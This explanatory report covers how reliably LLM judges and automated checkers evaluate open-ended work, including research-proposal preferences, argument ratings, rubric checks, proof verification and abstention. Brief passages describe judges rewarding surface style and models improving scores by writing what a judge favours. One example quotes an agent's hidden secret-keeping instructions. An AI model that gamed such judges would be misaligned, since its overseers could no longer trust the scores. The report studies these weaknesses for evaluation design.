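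A judge can score well above 50% without understanding the work. Chen and colleagues tested simple predictors that read only the surface form of answers, and these matched 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A judge that agrees with 67% of those votes may therefore have learned little more than which answers look good to people.

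Some items have more than one defensible rating, which is called rating indeterminacy. Usami and colleagues cite work by Guerdan and colleagues (2025) that distinguishes this from judge error. Forcing each rater to choose one rating hides the difference and can cause judges to be ranked in the wrong order.

In an invented example, raters label 100 customer-service replies as rude or not rude. Sixty are clear cases. The other 40 are dry jokes that a reasonable person could label either way, and most raters choose "not rude". Judge A is accurate on the clear cases but usually calls the jokes rude. Judge B makes more mistakes on the clear cases but usually agrees with most raters about the jokes.

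| | Clear cases right, of 60 | Jokes labelled as the majority did, of 40 | Score with one label per reply | Score if either label counts for the jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 57 | 10 | 67% | 97% |
| Judge B | 48 | 36 | 84% | 88% |

With one forced label, judge B scores 17 points higher, although it makes four times as many real mistakes. A company might still prefer judge B if it wants to match its customers' sense of humour, but judge B would be the wrong choice for identifying replies that are plainly rude or plainly fine.

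### Choosing between AI safety proposals

Research planning depends heavily on judging work that has no agreed right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

The study started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of those questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four researchers read each group of three proposals. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

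The researchers agreed about as often as they would have by guessing, which would give 50%. Their preferences matched those of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clear only for judgments made with strong confidence, at 68% after discussion, and these made up just 65 of the 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions to find out why people disagreed. The first two columns of the table give their results, and the third lists what might resolve each kind of disagreement.

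| Reason for disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| It was unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| They expected different results, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Doing the research, in some cases |
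| They gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about the weights |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

Over a third of the disagreements came from oversights or unclear text, which more care could fix. In another 23%, a right answer may exist but nobody can check it before the work is done. In the 21% about weights, two researchers could agree on every fact, including how each project would turn out, and still rank the proposals differently.

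To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 available pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Each pair's label is the confident researcher's preference, so the benchmark measures agreement with individual experts on the pairs they found easiest to tell apart.

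Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared one score per proposal, often from different people. On the 50 pairs where the same person had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The models did much worse. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort, so thinking for longer seemed to help it, but no other model improved with more effort in both formats tested.

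Giving models examples of researchers' past preferences raised some scores but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to learn which techniques particular researchers liked. That could help a model predict a named expert's preferences, but it's no reason to trust the model's judgment on a new kind of proposal.

### What 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be between about 50% and 70%. The researchers' score, based on 85 pairs, has a margin of about 9 points. If the two are treated as separate samples, the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is roughly 4 to 30 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same proposals appear in several pairs and all the labels come from ten people at two organisations.

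Testing more models also raises the top score expected by chance. Baig and colleagues tested 19, and if all of them had been guessing independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. The improvement with reasoning effort is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. A test would need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

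In November, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 pairs, a score has to fall below about 40% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A model that really was below chance would have consistent preferences that differed from the researchers', which is a different fault from having no preferences.

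Fable 5 showed signs of that fault on pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It scored 60% overall and 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18.

The likely reason is that the models judged how well each proposal answered the question. That may be a reasonable standard, but the researchers didn't use it. Their instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on it. The models' explanations suggest that the question drove 42% of their predictions on these pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

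### A knockout among eight proposals

An agent that generates many research ideas needs to choose among them. Suppose it runs a knockout tournament with eight proposals, in which a judge compares two at a time and the preferred one advances. The best proposal has to win three comparisons, so if the judge picks the better proposal with probability q and its errors are independent, the best one wins the tournament with probability q³. The last column assumes a random draw.

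| Accuracy on each pair | Best proposal wins | One of the best two wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% | 25% |
| 60% (Fable 5) | 22% | 39% |
| 77% (researchers) | 46% | 69% |
| 95% | 86% | 96% |

A judge with 60% accuracy does better than a random draw, but it still discards the best proposal nearly four times out of five. Raising its accuracy to 95% by majority voting would take about 65 independent votes on each pair, and repeated calls to one judge are far from independent.

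The independence assumption also affects the tournament result, because a judge that picks the best proposal in its first comparison will probably pick it in the next. In the extreme case, the judge picks the best proposal in every comparison or in none. With 60% accuracy, the best proposal would then win 60% of the time, instead of the 22% expected if errors were independent. Shared errors therefore raise the best proposal's average chance of winning the tournament, although they make voting less useful.

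Two other simplifications probably make the table too optimistic. It assumes the same accuracy for every pair, but the TASTE pairs all had large score differences, and a real tournament would include closer pairs. The most natural tournament would also compare eight answers to the same question, and Fable 5 did worst on pairs of that kind. If it were right on only 23% of them, the best proposal would win about 1% of the time, and picking at random would work much better. The 23% figure comes from only eighteen pairs, too few to rely on, but it is a good reason to test a judge on the kind of comparison it will make.

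### Rating arguments when the conclusion is disputed

Experts can sometimes agree about the quality of an argument when they can't agree about its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents LMCA, a dataset based on this idea. It covers questions in ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, AI safety and politics that have no accessible ground truth or accepted method for settling them. Each item pairs a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness, how central the disputed point is and how strongly the critique attacks it. They then give an overall rating.

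One position is an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because a statement about what someone believes is still factual. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

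Claude Opus 4 was misled by the weak critique, giving it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning.

The experts agreed less about individual qualities than about overall ratings. For a critique of approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates, four experts' ratings of its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, while their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Experts who rated the critique stronger tended to rate its point less central. The dataset's scoring therefore multiplies the strength and centrality ratings.

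LMCA uses a formula, not an LLM judge, to score a model's ratings against an expert's. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the loss is zero if the model puts them in the expert's order. Otherwise, it is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Suppose the expert gives three critiques 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. A model that swaps only the last two has an average loss of 0.1/3, or about 0.03. A model that puts the 0.5 critique first and leaves the other two in order has an average loss of (0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.2.

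The dataset has 951 critiques, and one expert, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of them. The next most active rater covered 211. The main results measure how well models match Cooper's ratings, so the standard is almost entirely one named expert's judgment.

Language models influenced the data indirectly. Cooper and colleagues included critiques on which their best LLM judges disagreed, which made the set especially hard for the judges of that time. Later models may do better partly because the critiques weren't selected to be hard for them. Cooper also reviewed the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest LLM judges. The raters noticed that critiques written by models were usually weak, while the team's own long critiques were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style.

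### Writing, law and finance

Published comparisons with people in other professions use varying standards. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of LLM judges came close to human graders, but it marked separate requirements in a rubric, which leaves less room for differences in taste than an overall preference does.

For creative writing, the evidence comes mostly from readers. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) cites a New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI text more than half the time when it was compared with passages by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin. A literary critic might well have chosen differently, and neither the critic nor the readers would be wrong by their own standards.

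Books can be judged later by their sales. Todd reports that about 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated and that these books bring in about 10% of revenue. People do buy them, but on those figures they earn on average a little under half as much per title as other books.

Todd cites Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. The two results appear to come from different versions of the benchmark, which may explain part of the improvement. A legal score also depends on who marks the work. A memo can meet every item on a marking scheme and still give advice that an experienced lawyer would reject.

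In finance, the evidence comes from Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026, he called AI's output mostly "garbage". Four months later, he said AI agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months. This is a striking change of mind from someone who pays for such work, but it is one executive's opinion, and no one compared the agents' work with an analyst's under controlled conditions.

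### Being behind and improving slowly

Researchers disagree about whether AI is catching up on work that has no agreed right answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Todd says the general argument that AI improves only where answers are easy to check confuses being worse at something with not improving quickly. Todd thinks AI is just a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

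The two descriptions can both be true. Suppose the longest verifiable task that AI can do doubles in length every six months, and open-ended tasks follow the same path two years later. When AI can do verifiable tasks that take a person 16 hours, it can do open-ended ones that take 1 hour. A year later, the figures are 64 hours and 4 hours. The gap has grown from 15 hours to 60, but the delay is still two years. The remaining disagreement is over whether the delay is getting longer, and settling that would require measuring both kinds of task on the same scale for several years.

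The TASTE results and a November test in political science are good evidence that AI is behind in choosing what to work on. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Todd accepts that AI is behind and that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

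The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. Todd relies on benchmarks with several different standards, and LLM judges don't set the scores for any of the four below.

| Benchmark | What determines the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Distance from an expert's ratings | Steady improvement over three years |
| TasteVal | Measured results of experiments | Best model ahead of the experts |
| Text Arena, creative writing | People's votes between two models | Steady improvement, with one brief setback |
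| New York Times quiz | Readers' choices | AI text preferred over half the time |

A rising score from an LLM judge could mean only that models have become better at writing answers that it scores highly. Human votes have a milder version of the same problem, since surface form alone predicted two-thirds of the votes in MT-Bench. Text Arena scores may therefore partly reflect improvements in presentation.

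LMCA is Todd's best evidence because its questions lack agreed answers. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and projects that models would match human experts in the first half of 2028. This assumes that the trend continues and that quirks of the question set don't account for much of it. A model that matched the experts would predict these raters' opinions as well as their colleagues do, but that wouldn't settle any of the philosophical questions.

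*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) supports a narrower claim than Todd draws from it. Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and used the results to design the next ones. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The problems were given in advance and each had a measurable score, so the benchmark tests skill at designing experiments when a program can check the outcome. It doesn't test the choice of problem, which the researchers in TASTE disagreed about.

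The apparent speed of progress depends heavily on the measure. Sherburn found that the best models' advantage has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by computing power saved, compared with every 14 months before that. When measured by final score, it doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ when extra computing power brings only small gains. If each doubling of computing power adds one point, a model that improves from 50 points to 52 has saved three-quarters of the computing power, though its score has hardly changed.

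TASTE is the best evidence on the other side. The models tested came out between October 2025 and August 2026, and nearly all scored within the range of chance. Wang's newer models did no better, even though Hall and Myers note that AI was by then rapidly solving very complex open problems in mathematics. On this task, at least, the gap seems to have widened. But the benchmark covers only about a year and could easily miss an improvement of five or ten points, so it can't show that progress is slow.

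Todd also argues that skill at verifiable tasks carries over to less verifiable ones. Cooper and colleagues found some support for this, since models with greater general ability scored higher on LMCA. But Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general agent benchmarks and still scored near chance on TASTE. Skills may carry over better to judging a written argument than to judging a project that nobody has tried.

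Todd's case rests on the view that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. This view fits work whose results are merely slow or expensive to obtain. With enough time and money, the researchers who expected different results from a technique could find out who was right. The view doesn't fit the disagreements about how to weigh importance against novelty, because no experiment would settle them. A developer can get around this by naming a client and training a model to predict that client's choices, which are easy to check. The model may become very reliable for that client, but a client with different priorities would have good reason to reject its advice.

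## Making a subjective check more reliable

A whole research report has no answer key, but a checker can answer many smaller questions about it, such as whether a total adds up, whether a cited study exists or whether the report covers a topic the client asked for. Developers can therefore replace one broad judgment with several narrow ones. Where a judgment has to stay broad, they can measure how often the checker gets it wrong and send doubtful cases to a person.

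### Judging one requirement at a time

A rubric replaces the question "Is this a good report?" with a list of separate requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models judge whether work meets such requirements. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items. Each item gives the judge one requirement and either a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, or the full record of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them. The team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

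The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding-agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge of each kind of work came within about a point of the human reference. If a judge that scores 94.7 makes both kinds of error equally often, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a requirement is met by about 18. In Iyengar's data, accepting a whole mathematics answer multiplied the odds that it was correct by only 1.8. Those judges were older, which explains some of the difference, but answering a narrow question about evidence on the page is also easier than judging a whole solution.

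RuVerBench covers only requirements that can be settled with evidence. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some were matters of preference, and others depended on missing information or combined several conditions. A requirement to use the "most up-to-date" information, for example, can't be checked definitively unless it names a date or a source. The scores also don't measure whether a list of requirements captures quality. A report can meet every requirement and still be worse than one that meets fewer, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics as a training reward.

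The judges mainly made two kinds of mistake: accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, and adding conditions that the requirement didn't contain. In one example adapted from a real item, a coding agent had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused but explained the rule. The agent was required not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge marked this requirement as met because the agent had kept the key secret.

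As judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 often made mistakes on different items. On average, any two models' errors overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means the share of the pair's combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. A second judge would therefore expose most of the first one's mistakes, but the two would still share far more than chance predicts.

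Peng and colleagues also tested other ways of running the judges, using a fifth of the benchmark. Checking four or five requirements in one call is cheaper, but it lowered every tested model's score on coding records, often by more than ten points. Repeated votes from one judge helped a little, with most of the gain coming within three to five votes. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Each of those results rests on only about 170 items, but a developer can't assume that a prompt that improves one judge will improve another.

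### Finding an error, then confirming it

A rubric works only if someone can list the requirements in advance. In a long argument, the mistake could be anywhere and of any kind. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. Its system, OSVerify, filters proofs before an expert reads them. It is designed to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of the valid ones.

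1. A language model splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each part again.
2. For the whole proof and for each part, a proposer lists possible errors and explains why each would invalidate the proof.
3. A validator examines each proposed error 16 times, with the full proof in view, and classes it as not real, minor or substantial.
4. The proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any single error received. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

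A missed error is worse than a false alarm from the proposer. The validator removes most false alarms, but it checks only the errors the proposer reports, so it can't catch one the proposer missed. Nie and colleagues expected validating a reported error to be easier than judging a whole proof, because the proposer has already done the searching.

They compared OSVerify with a vote of 16 judgments on the whole proof. Both methods used gpt-oss-120b, a relatively weak model, to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the checker to solve. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

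| Proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, competition level | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof, research level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did, and 57% fewer after the team trained the validator on examples of real and spurious errors. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't improve voting on the Putnam or First Proof problems.

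The saving is easiest to see as the number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one that survives the filter. With the symbols from the success formula, that number is

1 + (1 − p)f / (pt)

Suppose one proof in fifty is valid and the filter keeps 95% of the valid ones. Without a filter, the expert reads 50 proofs for each valid one. At the Putnam rejection rates, that falls to about 33 with voting, 16 with OSVerify and 6 with the trained validator.

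Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table using the same proofs they tested on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would be in practice. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, they set the threshold using 100 separate valid proofs. With a 5% target for rejecting valid proofs, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no invalid proofs at the same target. Because the test included only 50 valid proofs, OSVerify's true rate of rejecting valid proofs could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

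Another weakness of the Putnam comparison is that differences in style could have helped the checker, because the valid proofs are official solutions while language models wrote the invalid ones. The separate set of 100 valid proofs doesn't remove this problem. Language models wrote all the proofs in Hard2Verify, so it avoids the problem, and OSVerify still did better than voting there.

OSVerify has found errors that other checks missed. Using stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that the team gave it, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions survived after corrections. Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, says it also found an error in a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, after 12 rounds of review by leading models had found none. These cases show that the method can find subtle mistakes, but they don't include a count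 of false alarms. A proof that passes may also still be wrong, since more than a third of the invalid First Proof solutions passed even with the trained validator.

OSVerify accepts a proof unless it can confirm an error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) instead describes an agent that splits a proof into steps and accepts it only if it can write out the missing detail of every step. For each step, the agent lists what comes from the proof, what comes from outside sources and what is routine. To call a step flawed, it must name a specific error and then check that the error is real. It also rejects a proof after five consecutive rounds without progress.

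Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs of First Proof problems. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. A simpler method that judged each proof sentence by sentence rejected 9 of the invalid proofs and accepted 9 of the valid ones, so both were right on 18 of the 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", though Sun suspects that its training data included material about these public problems.

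A sample this small can't show that writing out every step helps. A checker that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject ten invalid proofs in a row about 6% of the time. The agent's mistakes on valid proofs are more informative. It rejected two valid proofs because they divided by matrix entries that could be zero under the stated definition, although specialists assume those entries are positive. A checker that requires full detail therefore needs to apply the conventions of the field, or it will reject work that experts consider complete.

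Both methods could apply to other kinds of argument, but someone first has to define what counts as a substantial error. Nie and colleagues point out that the same mistake can be harmless in a proof sketch and dangerous in working software. In a policy report, two experts might disagree about whether leaving out a cost invalidates the conclusion, and a second language model can't resolve that disagreement.

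### Letting the judge decline

A judge that must always answer will sometimes guess. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let the judge pass uncertain cases to a person instead. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is true or false without seeing the correct answer. A program reads q, the probability that the judge assigned to "true", and calculates

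uncertainty = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

This uncertainty is zero when the judge is certain and highest when q is 0.5. If it is below a first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results, and asks again. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the second verdict stands. Otherwise the judge abstains.

A program chooses the thresholds using a set of labelled answers. For each pair of thresholds, it counts how many answers the judge would decide and how many of those verdicts would be wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It keeps the pair that lets the judge decide the most answers while this limit stays within the target. A 5% target with 95% confidence requires at least 59 decided answers with no errors, 93 with one error or 124 with two.

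If a fixed pair of thresholds passes this test, the error rate among decided answers is within the target, with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires the labelled answers and the later ones to be independent draws from the same source, so the operator has to calibrate again if the task, the generator or the judge changes. Searching through many pairs on the same labelled answers weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues provide a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

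In the experiments, average error rates stayed within the target for all 32 combinations of judge, generator and question set. To achieve this, the judges left some questions undecided. The table shows the share of questions that Qwen3-14B decided when judging answers from Qwen3-8B.

| Question set | 5% error target | 10% error target | 20% error target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
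| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% |

The 21% in the first row was the highest of all 32 combinations at the 5% target. A company that needed that level of accuracy would still have to review most answers by hand. Web search made a large difference at looser targets. It raised the share of answers that Qwen3-8B could decide on Natural Questions from 7% to 82% with a 20% target.

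The guarantee covers the average over all decided answers, so a judge can meet it and still have a high error rate in one subject. For example, a hypothetical judge that decides 900 general questions with a 2% error rate and 100 medical questions with a 30% error rate makes 48 errors in 1,000 verdicts, which meets a 5% target. An operator who cares about medical questions has to calibrate the judge on them separately.

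The guarantee is also only as reliable as the labels. In the main experiments, another language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference. Badshah and colleagues leave subjective evaluation to future work, but cite two earlier methods that offer similar guarantees of agreement with human preferences. With labels from one client, such a method could limit how often the judge disagrees with that client. When people disagree as much as the researchers in TASTE did, the judge would probably have to abstain on nearly everything.

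### Programs that disagree

Some errors can be detected without labels. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) generate several programs for one task and run them on the same inputs. If each input has only one correct output and two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the error rate. For two programs to disagree, the first or the second must be wrong, so the chance of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates:

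chance that two programs disagree ≤ 2 × chance that one program is wrong

If two random programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the generator's programs must be wrong on at least 10% of inputs on average.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors and 66% of those in HumanEval. With GPT-4o, comparing two programs per task flagged only 33 to 40% of the tasks with errors, while comparing 50 flagged about 82%. More varied sampling also helped, because it made the model less likely to repeat the same mistake.

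In theory, the method avoids false alarms only when a task has a single correct behaviour. A request for "any route between two stations" can have several right answers, so two correct programs might return different ones. A flag also doesn't identify which program is faulty.

The method's bigger limitation is that it misses any mistake all the programs share. On MBPP tasks where the programs agreed, their outputs were wrong 19% of the time, compared with 30% across all tasks, so agreement is only modest evidence that a program is right. Because disagreement is much stronger evidence that something is wrong, the method is better for choosing which tasks to review than for approving answers.

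### Measuring the checker on a pilot

The error rates of these methods depend on the work being checked, so a developer needs labelled examples from the actual system. Iyengar's planner starts with a pilot, usually of 8 to 64 candidates per task. Each candidate has a correctness label and the checker's verdict. The planner estimates how difficulty and the checker's error rates vary between tasks, then predicts the results of different ways to use the budget, which can vary the generators, the number of candidates, the number of checker calls or the passing score.

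On tasks outside the pilot, the planner's choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget wasn't enough for even one answer from it.

A pilot can help choose a good plan even if it doesn't predict the success rate accurately. On MATH with a simulated checker, the largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen plan was only 0.54 points below the best one. Most of the error affected every plan equally, so it didn't change their ranking.

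Deciding whether a system is reliable enough to release is harder, because that depends on the rates themselves. Suppose a checker accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers in a pilot. Its true false acceptance rate could be from about 1.6% to 11.3%. On the harder task from the first worked example, where one candidate in fifty is right and t is 0.9, the precision ceiling could then be from 14% to 53%.

Labelling a sample of accepted answers gives a better estimate of precision than estimating p, t and f separately with the same effort. If 27 of 100 sampled answers are right, precision is probably between 19% and 37%. The separate rates are still useful for finding out what to improve.

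The developer should repeat the pilot whenever the generator changes. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of one model's wrong programs and 31% of another's. The developer should also repeat the pilot after changing the judge or the prompt, and after further training against the judge's score. For work without an agreed right answer, the labels should come from the person or group whose standard the system is meant to meet.

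### Narrowing the goal

Sometimes the best way to improve a subjective check is to ask for something easier to measure. For example, an agent told to make a model more trustworthy has no score to improve, but it could instead be told to reduce how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A program can measure this by asking a question, sending the objection and comparing the two answers. The agent can then try many methods and keep those that work.

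People still have to decide which failures matter and whether the measurements capture them. A model that learns to defend its correct answers could also become more stubborn about its wrong ones, so a measure of how often it defends correct answers would need a second measure of how often it accepts valid corrections. A narrower goal can leave out part of the original question. TasteVal, for example, measured how well models designed experiments but not how well they chose problems.

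### A design for a research-report agent

Suppose a city has lowered the speed limit on some of its streets for a year, and an agent writes a report on whether to extend the scheme. The table shows one way to divide the work of checking it.

| Part of the report | Main check | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| "Collisions on the trial streets fell by 18%, from 250 to 205." | **Execution:** several separately written programs recalculate the figures from the city's records | Any difference between the results, and one program to inspect |
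| "An earlier trial in another city reduced average speeds." | **Lookup:** a program finds the cited document, and a judge decides whether the passage supports the claim | Missing documents and cases where the judge abstains |
| The report covers costs, enforcement and bus journey times | **Rubric:** two judges check one requirement per call | Requirements on which the judges disagree |
| "The new limit caused the fall in collisions." | **Error search:** a proposer lists possible flaws and a validator examines each one | The argument, with any confirmed flaws |
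| "The council should extend the scheme." | **A person** | The whole recommendation |

The programs that recalculate the collision figures could all make the same mistake, such as counting a crash twice when two police officers reported it. Agreement between them wouldn't reveal this, so an analyst reads one of the programs and compares a few records with the original reports.

A program can confirm that a cited document exists and contains the quoted words, but a judge has to read the passage to decide whether, for example, a study of motorways supports a claim about residential streets. The team uses labelled citations from earlier reports to set the threshold at which the judge abstains.

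If a judge is right about each requirement 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 52% chance of being right about all 12 requirements in the rubric. The second judge exposes many of the mistakes. If failing a requirement would make the report unusable, a person also checks that requirement, even when both judges say the agent met it.

The claim about cause needs a different kind of check, because correct figures don't establish it. The proposer might point out that the city chose streets with unusually many collisions the year before, so collisions would probably have fallen anyway. The validator can check how the report says the city chose the streets. A traffic specialist then decides whether a comparison with similar streets answers the objection. The agent revises only the passages with confirmed problems, since changing a correct passage could introduce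 a mistake.

The recommendation depends on how the council weighs fewer injuries against longer journeys. The agent can set out both effects and show how the recommendation changes with different weights, but the councillors have to choose the weights. Before using the system for reports on another subject, or with a new generator, the team labels a fresh sample of claims and resets the thresholds.
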